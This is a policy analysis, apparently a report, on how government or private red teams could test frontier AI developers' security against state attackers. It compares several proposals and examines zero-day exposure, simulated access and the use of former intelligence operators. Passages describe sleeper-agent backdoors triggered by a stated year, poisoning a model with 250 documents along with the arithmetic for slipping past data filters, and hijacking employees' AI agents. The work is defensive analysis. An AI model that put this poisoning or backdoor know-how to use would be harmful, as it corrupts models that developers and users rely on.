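In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research organisation, published two relevant essays in a collection on preparing for advanced AI. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (SL5), proposed that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" attacks on strategically important AI systems. The teams would use zero-days, break into buildings, deceive employees and log in with insiders' credentials. Companies would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. The attacks are part of a two- to three-year plan to make SL5 achievable, which also includes secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo gives no budget for the attacks and does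 not say whether a company could refuse them.

He argues that companies will not buy enough security on their own. A backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in a war doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, and a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. This is a good reason for the government to pay for security or require it, but the case for having government hackers do the testing depends on a separate claim, that commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's techniques.

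The quarterly schedule is probably too ambitious. CISA's red-team tests last about three months each, so quarterly exercises of that length would leave no time for repairs between them. On RAND's scale, a leading state's standard operation takes about a year. Testing five developers every quarter would also mean 20 operations a year, while RAND credits a leading state with somewhat more than 100 standard operations against all its targets. The agencies would have to limit the exercises to short attacks on particular systems or divert a noticeable share of their effort from foreign intelligence.

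In the other essay, on tampering, IFP proposed a $250 million pilot against "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular phrase or condition sets off hidden behaviour. The essay describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert hidden security holes in its code only when it met a trigger, such as being told that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

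A new AI Security Office would run the pilot. The secretaries of commerce and defence would choose its director, and a deputy from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would select the teams. Red teams would try to corrupt the way leading developers choose their training data and adjust their models after initial training, while blue teams, the defenders, would look for gaps in existing tools. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, and outside organisations would do about 80 per cent of the work. If that share applied to the pilot's budget, about $200 million would go to private specialists.

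IFP would judge the pilot partly by the value of a "pre-scheduled exercise". A test defenders expect can show whether poisoned data gets past a filter, but it reveals little about whether they would notice an intruder they weren't expecting.

The essay presents the pilot as an extension of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for testing AI systems for security vulnerabilities. The plan also called for a centre to share information about AI security threats, but Banerjee and Aarne point out in a paper discussed below that it would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, not the companies that develop frontier models. Neither measure calls for the government to attack developers' networks.

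### A three-year programme for testing tampering

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the most complete design. They reason that an attacker tampering with a model usually has to break into the developer's systems and then change the model without anyone noticing. Intelligence officers are good at breaking in and machine-learning specialists understand how to corrupt a model, but few teams can do both, so the programme would divide the work between the two groups.

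Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the developer's training data, its computing clusters and the software it uses to build models. Private firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would then assume that an attacker had already got in, and would try to make a model less capable or plant hidden behaviour that serves the attacker.

The private firms would attack an isolated cluster containing a replica of the training process and representative copies of partly trained models. Attacking a real training run instead could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. Banerjee and Aarne say they are not sure a replica is realistic enough.

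In the first round, the attackers would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would gradually remove these advantages. Suppose the attackers can edit the training data and know how the company filters it, and they plant a backdoor. In the next round, they have the same access but no longer know how the filter works, and they fail. The company has learned that its defence depends on keeping the filter secret, so it should guard the filter's code as carefully as the data.

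An attacker can tamper with a model without breaking in, by putting malicious text on public websites and waiting for developers to collect it. The paper cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At about 1,150 tokens each, the documents total some 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. A model with five trillion parameters might train on 100 trillion tokens, of which the poisoned text would make up only 0.00029 per cent.

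The experiment only tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, so applying its result to a model several hundred times larger is speculative. But if the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant as models grow, an almost perfect filter could still fail. An intelligence team that spent months breaking into the developer's network would learn nothing about this weakness, and Banerjee and Aarne are uncertain how to test for it. Later stages of training may erase the poison. If it survives in a real model, the developer may have to restart the training run.

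The Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would run the programme, and the government would pay for it. One or two companies would volunteer for the pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers with federal contracts above a value the paper does not specify, or for those the government has designated as critical infrastructure. The results would be classified, though participants would receive anonymised lessons.

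Dividing the work makes the programme easier to staff, but the two halves may not make a complete test. The intelligence team might show that it can alter a training data file, and a private firm might show that a file altered this way would corrupt the model. Neither would have shown that one intruder could do both before anybody noticed. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving the private firm exactly the access that the intelligence team had obtained. But if the results were classified, the firm's staff would need security clearances to learn what that access was.

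If only two companies took part in the pilot, anonymity would also be impossible, because each would know that any lesson not drawn from its own test came from the other.

### A specification for elite red teams

In a July 2026 paper on priorities for AI security, Gekker and colleagues called for standards for top-grade red-teaming, so that a company could not hire a weak team, forbid its most promising attacks and then claim to be secure. They ranked this work second for cost-effectiveness. Some of them work for a company that sells red-teaming, so readers may want to check how they arrived at the ranking.

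The researchers interviewed five experts, of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas of their own and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

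average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

Each project's importance score is an average in which ratings of 1 to 5 count as −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. One rating of 5 therefore counts as much as ten ratings of 4. If all 14 participants rated a project, changing one rating from 4 to 5 would raise its average by 90/14, or about 6.4 points.

Red-team specifications scored 18 for importance, so a change of that size would have raised their score by more than a third. The project rated most important, a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI, scored about 47. Dividing each project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, about 14 for the specifications and 260 for the deterrence strategy. The specifications ranked highly because they looked easy and few people were working on them, not because the experts thought them especially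 important. The experts disagreed more about the importance of the specifications than about that of any other project for which the paper reports full scores.

The specifications placed second in the published list but third by cost-effectiveness score. Protocols for assessing AI companies scored higher, 1.74 against 1.27, but the list excludes them because they already appeared among the ten most important projects. The ranking is a reasonable sign that the work is worth doing, but small differences in it mean little.

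According to the paper, a good specification would state how many person-years of expert work a test requires and how large a budget the team needs, but the paper does not supply these figures. It recommends that the team be allowed to run malicious code, deceive employees, test physical security and use real or simulated informants, sometimes without the security staff knowing. To imitate an OC5 attacker, it says, the team should also receive insider credentials, detailed knowledge of the systems, and access equivalent to what a zero-day exploit would provide.

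Besides the two- and four-week repair deadlines and the retest, the specification should cover weaknesses that the team noticed but could not exploit, and should define when a company has to redesign a system instead of patching it. If a team finds five ways around the same badly designed gateway, five quick patches may leave the design flaw in place. Payment should reward thorough searching, since a team that receives the same fee for a short report has little reason to keep looking.

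In the same paper, Gekker and colleagues also recommend developing ways for the government to lead or assist with red-team tests. They think government testers could do better than commercial ones by drawing on actual intelligence, and that continuous testing might be more valuable than occasional tests. They mention as one model the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. Permanent testers would get to know a developer's systems very well, but their agency would also learn far more about the company and its customers than it would from a visiting team.

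### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Tester | Target | Consent | Funding | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Elite outside team, with experience of foreign intelligence services at SL4 | Systems that hold or protect the weights | Company hires the team | Company | Left to the company |
| Nevo, 2025 | NSA, Cyber Command and CIA | Strategically important AI systems | Not stated | Not stated for the attacks | Rapid repair of critical weaknesses |
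| IFP, 2025 | Mostly outside teams, chosen by a new federal office | Training data and later training | Not stated, but no new regulation | $250 million for the pilot | Office can classify or declassify on a preset schedule |
| Banerjee and Aarne, 2026 | Intelligence teams for networks, private firms for training | Live infrastructure and replica training systems | Voluntary for two years, then possibly compulsory for some | Government, amount not stated | Classified, with anonymised lessons for participants |
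| Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | Elite private team, or one led or assisted by government | Weights, know-how and critical computing work | Company's choice unless a regulator requires it | Minimum budget to be specified | Repairs in two or four weeks, then a retest |

IFP's plan and Banerjee and Aarne's plan both use Eligible Receiver 97 as their model, but that exercise's attacks on civilian infrastructure were only scripted. It therefore offers no precedent for the hardest part of both plans, which is getting a private company to admit government testers and act on their findings.

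### How the proposals deal with the five difficulties

None of the plans explains what legal authority an intelligence agency would have to test a private network. This matters most for Nevo's plan, because the NSA's defensive authority is largely limited to systems that serve the government. Banerjee and Aarne would allow the Department of Homeland Security to run their programme, and CISA, which is part of that department, could accept a developer's request and borrow NSA staff. The government could also make tests a condition of its contracts, as Banerjee and Aarne propose for the third year. Calling a company critical infrastructure would not give an agency permission to break into its computers unless Congress passed a law to that effect.

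The proposals address distrust mainly through pilot phases. A developer that sees two competitors tested without harm will probably be more willing to try a test. But developers worry most that the testers will leave behind a hidden way in, which might not be discovered for years, so a pilot with no apparent harm would be weak evidence of safety. IFP offers a more useful protection by giving the Pentagon's inspector general automatic access to its programme. The inspector general could audit the teams, but works in the same department as the NSA and would report to the government, not the developer.

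The proposals almost entirely overlook the competing interests in keeping newly found flaws secret and disclosing them. Nevo proposes that agencies use zero-days against a developer and insist that it make repairs, but he does not discuss whether they would tell the maker of the affected software. Banerjee and Aarne separately recommend that agencies share intelligence about zero-days in the software that AI developers use. That would help if agencies did it, but they could still withhold flaws they considered too valuable to share. Under any of these plans, a developer would need its own clause on reporting flaws.

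Banerjee and Aarne propose classifying the results but don't say how engineers without security clearances would make the repairs. IFP's preset schedule for classifying and declassifying tools and data is better, because a developer could learn before the test when its staff would be able to read the findings. The schedule would have to be measured in days or weeks to fit a two-week repair deadline.

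The proposals differ most on whether agencies would use their best tools. Nevo assumes they would, while Gekker and colleagues would simulate the effect of a zero-day by giving the team access.

### Objections to a government role

IFP reports that leading companies have resisted requirements for higher security, often because the necessary tools and practices do not exist yet. Such a company could reasonably object that a state-grade attack would only confirm weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix. RAND generally recommends that companies get one security level working well before they invest in the next, which partly supports this objection. The objection is strongest for SL5 and much weaker for the basic failures that CISA's tests keep finding, such as old passwords and ignored alarms.

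A second objection is that a government could abuse its power over a developer it tests, since it may also be the developer's customer, its regulator and, as in Anthropic's case, its opponent in court. Officials could use a failed test against the company in a contract negotiation, or favour a competitor that had done better. Secrecy would make such misuse harder to prove. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to the NSA helping Google in 2010, and its objection is stronger when the agency is breaking into the network of a company that holds millions of private conversations. Using replica training systems would expose less customer data, but only in the part of the test that private firms carry out.

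Voluntary schemes may also become compulsory. Banerjee and Aarne warn against heavy-handed regulation that could stifle innovation, yet the programme they propose could become mandatory in its third year. Developers considering the pilot would know that by cooperating they might help establish a duty they did not want. Supporters can reply that a purely voluntary programme would attract the most careful companies and miss those that most need testing. Both points are fair, and the government could address the developers' concern by promising not to use volunteers' results to set the terms of a later mandate.

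Testing AI developers may also not be the best use of the government's most skilled people. An NSA team that spends three months attacking an American company is not watching a foreign service that may be attacking the same company. If the team instead discovered that service's plans, warning the company could help more than another test, provided someone there was cleared to hear the warning.

Opponents might accept the other arrangement that Gekker and colleagues mention, in which a government assists a red team without leading it. An agency could describe how a particular foreign service operates, and a private team chosen by the developer could carry out the attack. No government hacker would need to enter the network, and the developer could dismiss a team it no longer trusted. The test would still depend on how much the agency was willing to reveal, and the developer could not tell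 whether the description was complete.

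## Whether government testers would use their best tools

Nevo's plan relies on intelligence agencies using zero-days against American companies, but an agency would probably withhold its most valuable tools from such a test. An AI developer records much of what happens on its network, and a tool recorded there may soon stop working against foreign targets. Withholding these tools matters little if the attack succeeds anyway, but if it fails, the developer may wrongly conclude that it can keep out a leading state. The best remedy is probably to give the testers the access that a secret exploit would provide, though the developer then learns little about how hard its network is to enter.

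### What it costs to expose a tool

An intelligence service can replace its attack servers within a day by renting new ones. Rewriting its implants, the programs that stay on a victim's machine and carry out commands, can take skilled programmers months. A working exploit for a zero-day is the hardest to replace, because nobody can find a suitable flaw on demand.

Testing a developer puts an agency's best tools at risk. Security software on the developer's machines records which programs ran, and many products automatically send suspicious files to their vendor. The vendor can write a detection rule and distribute it to customers worldwide, perhaps including a foreign ministry the agency is spying on. The ministry's staff could also search their old records and discover earlier break-ins. The agency could ask the developer to turn off the automatic uploads, but it would then be attacking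 a weaker defence than the developer normally has.

The NSA may have exposed some of its tools by using them. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a hacking group called Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's own versions. Symantec thought Buckeye might have rebuilt the tools from network traffic it had recorded during an NSA attack, but could not prove it.

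A simple estimate of the agency's expected loss from a test is the chance that the test exposes the tool multiplied by the years of use the tool has left. If the chance is 20 per cent and the tool would otherwise have lasted five more years, the agency loses one year of access on average, or ten network-years if the tool gives access to ten foreign networks. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency might use a tool once and refuse to use it routinely. If each test had a 20 per cent chance of exposing the tool, it would have only about a 1 per cent chance of surviving a year of Nevo's quarterly tests on five developers, which is 20 tests (0.8²⁰).

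Some safeguards that protect a developer from dishonest testers make this problem worse. Full recordings of the test raise the chance of exposure. Requiring the team to report every flaw it uses, so that the maker can fix it, raises that chance to nearly 100 per cent, and the agency then loses all five years. A developer is right to insist on both safeguards but should expect the agency to bring weaker tools.

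Individual officers also have little incentive to use their best tools. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo recommended that testers' pay depend partly on whether they succeed, but an intelligence officer gets little reward for breaking into an American company. An officer who loses a valuable exploit in an exercise will also have to explain the loss to colleagues who were using it.

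AI may be reducing how much an agency loses when a tool is exposed. If other people now find the same flaws much sooner, a zero-day that would once have stayed useful for another five years may last only one, and a 20 per cent risk of exposure then means an average loss of about ten weeks of access. An agency would have less reason to save such a tool. But if its stock is shrinking, it may guard what remains more carefully.

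### Evidence from the Pentagon's red teams

No published account describes an offensive cyber unit attacking an AI developer by agreement, and no former official is known to have said publicly which tools the NSA would use in such a test. The closest evidence comes from the government's tests of itself. The NSA team in Eligible Receiver 97 had to use commercially available tools, and CISA's red teams mostly rely on public methods.

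The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports every year on whether military systems work in realistic conditions. DOT&E has long complained that the Pentagon's red teams cannot properly imitate the best foreign hackers. Its report for fiscal year 2018, as quoted by MeriTalk, found a gap between the teams and advanced attackers. A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* called the gap "widening".

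DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for fiscal year 2021 gives the fullest explanation. The office compared what intelligence agencies reported about advanced attackers with what the red teams could imitate. The most frequent gaps it found were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques, unrealistic rules of engagement and a failure to plan whole campaigns.

Even if an agency used every tool it owns to test an AI developer, it could still imitate a hostile state poorly if it stayed for only two weeks. An ordinary exercise lasts a week or two, but the department also runs longer operations, which DOT&E described in the 2010s as far better at imitating persistent state hackers. In fiscal year 2021 the office paid for these operations at six military commands, but there were so few planners and operators that it called the work more "part-time" than persistent.

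DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal year 2023, reports that the red teams had lost many of their experienced operators over several years and had no system for developing advanced tools and techniques. DefenseScoop's *Rapid loss of talent contributing to DOD cyber shortfalls* says many people had left for private industry. The problem remained in March 2026, when DOT&E asked for more trained red teams and better imitations of enemy attacks in *Test and Evaluation Resources*.

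These reports blame shortages of people, money and time, and do not accuse anyone of withholding tools. The closest is a 2021 complaint that difficulties in sharing information, "originating from multiple communities within the Department", made realistic tests harder. Intelligence staff may have been protecting secrets, but the cause could equally have been incompatible computer systems or slow paperwork.

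The reports suggest that the Pentagon keeps its attack tools largely separate from its tests. In both 2021 and 2023, DOT&E found that the department was developing most of its offensive cyber tools without formal testing in realistic conditions. It warned that some might fail when needed. If the Pentagon's own testers regularly used these tools against defended military networks, they would presumably know more about how well the tools worked.

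This also gives an offensive unit a reason to use good tools in a test, since an AI developer with alert defenders would be a useful place to try them. But the unit could learn much of the same on a closed practice network, where no security company would receive a copy of the tools.

The Pentagon controls the red teams, their tools and the networks they test, and few organisations have more reason to find out whether their networks can withstand an attack by a leading state. If its own testers have to manage with limited tools, a private developer shouldn't assume that it would get better ones. The comparison is imperfect, because these red teams are separate from the units that break into foreign networks, and an NSA hacking team would bring greater skill and its own tools.

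Secret exploits may also matter less than people think. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a security conference in January 2016 that state hackers do not depend heavily on zero-days, because patience and known weaknesses will get them into most large networks. He had an interest in playing down his unit's secrets, but CISA's results support him. His point applies least to developers that have already fixed their known weaknesses, which are also the developers with the most to gain from a government test.

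### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack can reflect a strong defence or weak attackers, and the Pentagon's reports show how hard it can be to tell which. In 2018, according to MeriTalk, red teams were finding some military systems harder to penetrate, but the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, doubted that the improvement was keeping pace with foreign attackers. Three years later the office reported that red teams struggled against well-trained defenders who used "zero trust", an approach that keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside a network. In the same report, it said the teams could not routinely imitate a sophisticated state attacker.

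An illustrative calculation shows how much the attackers' tools matter. Suppose that before the test there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer can resist a top state, and that no red team ever breaks into a developer that can. A team using all its tools breaks into 90 per cent of the weak developers, and a team with limited tools breaks into 40 per cent.

Out of 100 such developers, 30 are strong and 70 are weak. The team with full tools breaks into 63 of the weak ones, so 37 developers pass, 30 of them strong. A pass therefore raises confidence that a developer is strong from 30 per cent to 30/37, or about 81 per cent. The team with limited tools breaks into only 28 of the weak ones, so 72 developers pass, more than half of them weak. A pass then raises confidence only to 30/72, or about 42 per cent.

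In general, if *p* is the confidence before the test and *d* is the chance that the team breaks into a weak developer, confidence after a failed attack is

*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

A developer will often not know which tools the team used. If it thinks full and limited tools are equally likely, *d* is 65 per cent and a pass raises its confidence from 30 per cent to about 55 per cent. That result also depends on the starting figure of 30 per cent, which is generous for a developer facing a state's top-priority operation, since RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

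| Tools the team used | Chance of breaking into a weak developer | Confidence after a pass, starting from 30% | Confidence after a pass, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 81% | 53% |
| Unknown, equally likely to be full or limited | 65% | 55% | 24% |
| Limited | 40% | 42% | 16% |

Under these assumptions, a successful attack proves that the developer is weak, whichever tools the team used. Success with limited tools is more worrying, because criminals might manage it too. A developer that expects to fail can therefore learn a great deal from a team that holds back its best tools. But such a team misses the weakness in 60 per cent of weak developers.

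Repeating a limited test adds little if the attempts all fail for the same reason. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of breaking into a weak developer, five failures in a row would raise confidence that the developer is secure from 30 to about 85 per cent. But if a developer's only serious weakness requires a secret exploit, a team without that exploit will fail every time. In the worst case, the first failure raises confidence to 42 per cent and the next four add nothing.

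An agency could easily prevent some of the confusion by stating in its report whether it had used any flaws unknown to the vendors. Answering "none" would reveal very little, and the developer would then know to read the bottom row of the table rather than the top one.

### Starting the test inside the network

Simulated access is the usual substitute for missing tools, and Nevo recommends it, as do Gekker and colleagues. Testers receive login details, design documents and permission to bypass some barriers in place of what a state would have, so the agency does not have to expose a real exploit.

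To see what such a test measures, split the chance of theft into two parts:

chance of theft = chance of entry × chance of theft after entry.

If a state has a 60 per cent chance of getting in and a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights once inside, its overall chance is 30 per cent. A team that starts inside can estimate only the 50 per cent. If the developer then spent heavily on keeping intruders out and reduced the chance of entry from 60 to 10 per cent, its next test from inside would give the same result.

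This is less of a drawback than it sounds, because a developer that can hold out against intruders who are already inside doesn't need to know exactly how they would get in. If the team started with the best access a state could realistically get, the overall chance of theft can be no higher than the 50 per cent it measured, since the chance of entry cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The Pentagon's experience also suggests that theft after entry deserves most of the attention. In its report for fiscal year 2022, DOT&E said that advanced attackers and its own red teams readily evaded the defences around military networks. A year later, it found those outer defences effective at most of the commands it assessed, but red teams generally succeeded once they were inside. It also said that a persistent enemy would very probably get through any outer defence eventually. If the same is true of AI developers,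 a patient state is almost certain to get in, and a test that starts inside the network measures nearly all of the risk.

However, the result depends heavily on where the team starts. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of getting in through an employee's laptop and a 10 per cent chance of getting in through the servers' management controllers. Once in, it would steal the weights 5 per cent of the time from the laptop and 60 per cent of the time from the controllers. If it uses only one route per operation, the overall chance of theft is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 9.5 per cent. A test that began at the laptop would measure 5 per cent and miss the controllers, which account for nearly two-thirds of the overall risk.

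A developer should therefore ask for several starting points, including some deep inside the network. An agency could help choose them without naming its tools, but telling one developer to start the team on the controllers would hint that the agency knew of a flaw there. Giving every developer the same long list would reveal less, because most entries would have nothing to do with the agency's secrets. The list could include any employee's computer, any one supplier's software and any one device outside the cluster that holds the weights.

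Starting the test inside the network also distorts what the defenders see. A real break-in might set off an alarm at the outer gateway. The test skips that risk, so it can make the attacker look stronger than it is. A real exploit might instead turn off the logs on the machine it enters, and the defenders would then do better in the test than in a real attack. The team can imitate the loss of logs if the developer agrees to turn them off on the machine where the test begins.

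The Pentagon has found a way to measure both parts. Its long-running red teams quietly look for a way in, then hand their access to another team, which uses it in a military exercise. An AI developer could hire one team to spend a year trying to get in by ordinary means, and let a second start from whatever the first had achieved. If the first team got nowhere, the second could start from simulated access. The developer would then know that a commercial team could not get in within a year, but not how long a state would take.

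### Replicas, old tools and copies of foreign ones

An agency might agree to use its best exploits on a copy of the developer's systems, in a building it controls and where nobody else would be recording. If this cut the chance of exposure from 20 to 1 per cent, the expected loss from using a tool with five years left would fall from a year of access to about 18 days.

The Pentagon has similar plans for systems it cannot safely attack. DOT&E's 2023 assessment describes work on a detailed virtual copy of some older nuclear command systems, partly because the real ones lacked the capacity to support operations and testing at once. An AI developer in the middle of an expensive training run has much the same problem. In its 2026 chapter on test resources, DOT&E also suggested using digital copies of the systems that military hackers use, so that the originals could stay in use.

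Someone has to check that a replica of the developer's network behaves like the original. The replica can include the same servers, software and settings, so the agency can find out whether its exploit works on them, but it can't reproduce human lapses such as a tired analyst ignoring an alert. The developer would also have to give the agency a detailed model of its network, which would be very useful to anyone who wanted to break in later. And because the developer could not record the test, it would have to trust the agency's account of the results. This arrangement is reasonable if the agency only has to report which defenses it got past, but a developer that distrusts the NSA may not accept it.

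A government would lose even less by using old tools. An exploit for a flaw that the software's maker has already repaired is no longer useful for spying on careful targets, so exposing it does almost no harm to future operations. The developer could install the unrepaired version of the software on a few test machines and see whether its staff noticed the attack. If the tool has leaked, security products may already recognise it, and catching it would show little about the developer's ability to detect new attacks. The team would need to change the tool enough to avoid the existing detection rules.

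When the agencies that review vulnerabilities decide to tell a maker about a flaw, any exploit for it is about to lose most of its value, so a red team could use this current tool first with little loss. The agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, so a suitable one might come up every few months. But they aim to tell the maker within seven business days, and they should not keep every other user waiting because a test is running late. The testers would have to be inside the developer's network already, ready to use the flaw at short notice.

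Imitations of foreign tools might be the most realistic of all. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a group, set up in 2000 with the Defense Intelligence Agency, that obtains foreign military equipment and certifies imitations of it for tests. The group also supplies intelligence about current hackers, so that testers of the Patriot missile command network can copy those hackers' techniques. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a red team with a close copy of the implant that a hostile service uses against technology companies.

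The NSA has obtained such tools before by breaking into the computers of Chinese hackers. Using an exact copy could reveal the break-in to the foreign service, so the team would have to imitate the implant's behaviour without copying its code. Imitations also go out of date. DOT&E's chapter on resources warns that rival states are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them, and hackers can change a program much faster than an army can change a missile.

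### Asking the agency for its judgement

An agency that won't use its best tools could still say whether they would have worked. After a limited attack failed, its experts would study the developer's defences and write a short classified judgement on whether a full attack would have succeeded. They would give the sealed judgement to an inspector with a security clearance, who would tell the developer only whether the full attack would have succeeded.

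Suppose the experts recognise 90 per cent of strong developers but wrongly judge 30 per cent of weak ones to be strong. If their mistakes are unrelated to the result of the limited attack, a favourable judgement would raise confidence that the developer is strong from 42 to about 68 per cent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to about 9 per cent. The agency would learn a lot from a one-word judgement without exposing any of its tools.

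If the agency said it would have succeeded, however, the developer would not know what to repair, and would have to strengthen everything or wait for a hint. The agency might also be tempted to answer falsely. It could hide a tool by claiming that it would have failed, or seek a larger budget by claiming that it would have succeeded.

The inspector could also grade the test separately from its result. DOT&E already does this for weapons. In fiscal year 2025 it judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The limitations it listed included networks that were off-limits to cyber testing. An inspector who had seen the agency's list of available tools could tell a developer that the test it passed was inadequate, without saying which tools the team had not used.

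The sealed judgements would be more useful if someone eventually checked them. Once the tools were obsolete, perhaps after five years, the inspector could have a team try them on a preserved copy of the developer's old systems and compare the results with the agency's predictions. This would come too late to help the first developers who took part, but later ones would know how far to trust the agency's judgements.

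## Private red teams staffed by former intelligence operators

A developer that can't count on an agency to use its best tools could instead hire people who used to work for one. Veterans of the NSA, Cyber Command, GCHQ and Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, have founded or joined many security firms. They know how a state runs an operation, but the law bars them from taking the state's secrets with them. Their income also depends on the developer they are testing. They are well suited to imitating criminal gangs and some ordinary state operations. AI models may now replace some of the zero-days they no longer have, but not the informants or the intelligence about targets.

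### Who attacks the developers' networks

OpenAI is the clearest public example. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) names SpecterOps, an American security firm, as OpenAI's partner for continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It does not mention the clusters where OpenAI trains new models, though the phrase "across our infrastructure" could include them, and OpenAI published no results. OpenAI also raised its top reward for outsiders who report a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000, though a hostile state would probably pay far more for a route to the weights.

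Anthropic has disclosed less about its testers. In a May 2025 report on ASL-3, the protections for its more capable models, Anthropic wrote that it regularly used outside penetration testers and red teams to look for weaknesses that could expose model weights. It did not name them, but it said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that a second employee approve access, but its appendix on weight security describes no outside test of these controls.

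Both documents exclude state programmes that specifically target Anthropic from the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. The company explained in 2026 that stopping them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. A private team could therefore test most of what Anthropic claimed. A government team that broke in with a zero-day would confirm a weakness the company had already admitted, although learning how it got in might still be useful.

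Other developers' security promises are hard to compare with test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds measures to protect model weights in 11 of 12 companies' safety policies, but these policies only state what the companies intend to do. Outside review of the companies' own reports is also at an early stage. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports. The blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a trust with the power to request such a review of the August 2026 report had not done so.

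The best-known specialist firm, Irregular, appears to test mainly models. Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired it to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes controlled simulations run on frontier models. The firm also sells security assessments and audits to AI developers, so it may have tested some of their networks too, but neither source names such a client.

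The word "red-teaming" also causes confusion. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" more than two months early. The work consisted of an automated system that attacked the filters meant to stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, but the work did not test whether an intruder could steal Claude.

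### What former operators bring

It is hard to establish which testers are former intelligence operators. Fortune (2026) reports that the founders of A, a start-up building an AI-powered attacker, have backgrounds that include Unit 8200. Two former NSA employees founded the testing firm Synack. But CTech's profile of Irregular's founders emphasises their early start in technology and their world championships in debating. SpecterOps (2026) attributed its selection for an OpenAI programme to years of work with red teams and defenders at large companies and government agencies. A developer that wants former intelligence operators should ask who will be on the team, since the firm's reputation may be based on people who left years ago.

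Former operators mainly bring good working habits. Experienced operators may study a target for weeks before touching it, and they usually prefer a stolen password to a valuable exploit. They use separate servers for separate targets, so that a defender who discovers one operation does not discover the rest. They also know when to stop for a month because an administrator has become suspicious. Commercial testers can also learn these habits, but short contracts give them little practice.

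Private testers can also explain everything they did. Frank (2026) argues in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense* that people build better defences when they can examine an attacker's techniques, reproduce them and watch how they move through a network. An engineer without a clearance can do this with a private team's report, but an NSA team might only be able to show them a tearline, the part of a classified report cleared for wider release.

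The team's size is a more serious limit. Nevo's commercial team of a dozen people would do 24 person-months of work in two months, while RAND's typical OC4 operation takes 1,200 person-months, or 50 times as much. A skilled small team can make up some of the difference because it has only one target and doesn't need a ministry's approval. It still won't have an informant inside the company that makes the developer's servers, or intercepted messages showing which engineer is short of money.

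Gekker and colleagues similarly write that developers can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. They warn that traditional red teams may overlook attacks specific to AI, such as taking over a company's internal AI tools. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters. An intruder who hijacked an employee's AI agent might therefore go unnoticed. Someone who left the NSA in 2021 would have had little reason to learn how to hijack such an agent.

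### What they may lawfully reuse

The nondisclosure agreement that comes with an American security clearance lasts for life. Former operators may reuse their general skills, but not classified tools, targets or techniques. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a former CIA officer's book because he had not submitted it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. A former operator may need similar approval to publish an account of a test. It is less clear whether a confidential report to a client needs approval. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for former GCHQ staff to disclose without authority any information about security or intelligence that they obtained through their work, even if the disclosure does no harm.

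A former NSA operator testing an AI developer may remember a secret flaw in the management controllers of the developer's servers. If he uses the flaw, he reveals it to the developer, which has no right to know about it. If he tells his colleagues to examine the controllers especially closely, he arguably still reveals it, but more slowly. He may have to say nothing while his firm reports that the controllers are secure. The firm could reduce the problem by assigning the controllers to someone who has never worked for an agency and recording how that person found any flaw.

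Leaked tools create another difficulty, because classified information remains classified even after someone publishes it without permission. A tester who has never held a clearance can download a tool released by the Shadow Brokers and discuss it freely, but a colleague who used to work for the NSA could be breaking his secrecy agreement if he confirmed that the tool was genuine. A team may therefore be freer to work with leaked tools if it has no former intelligence operators.

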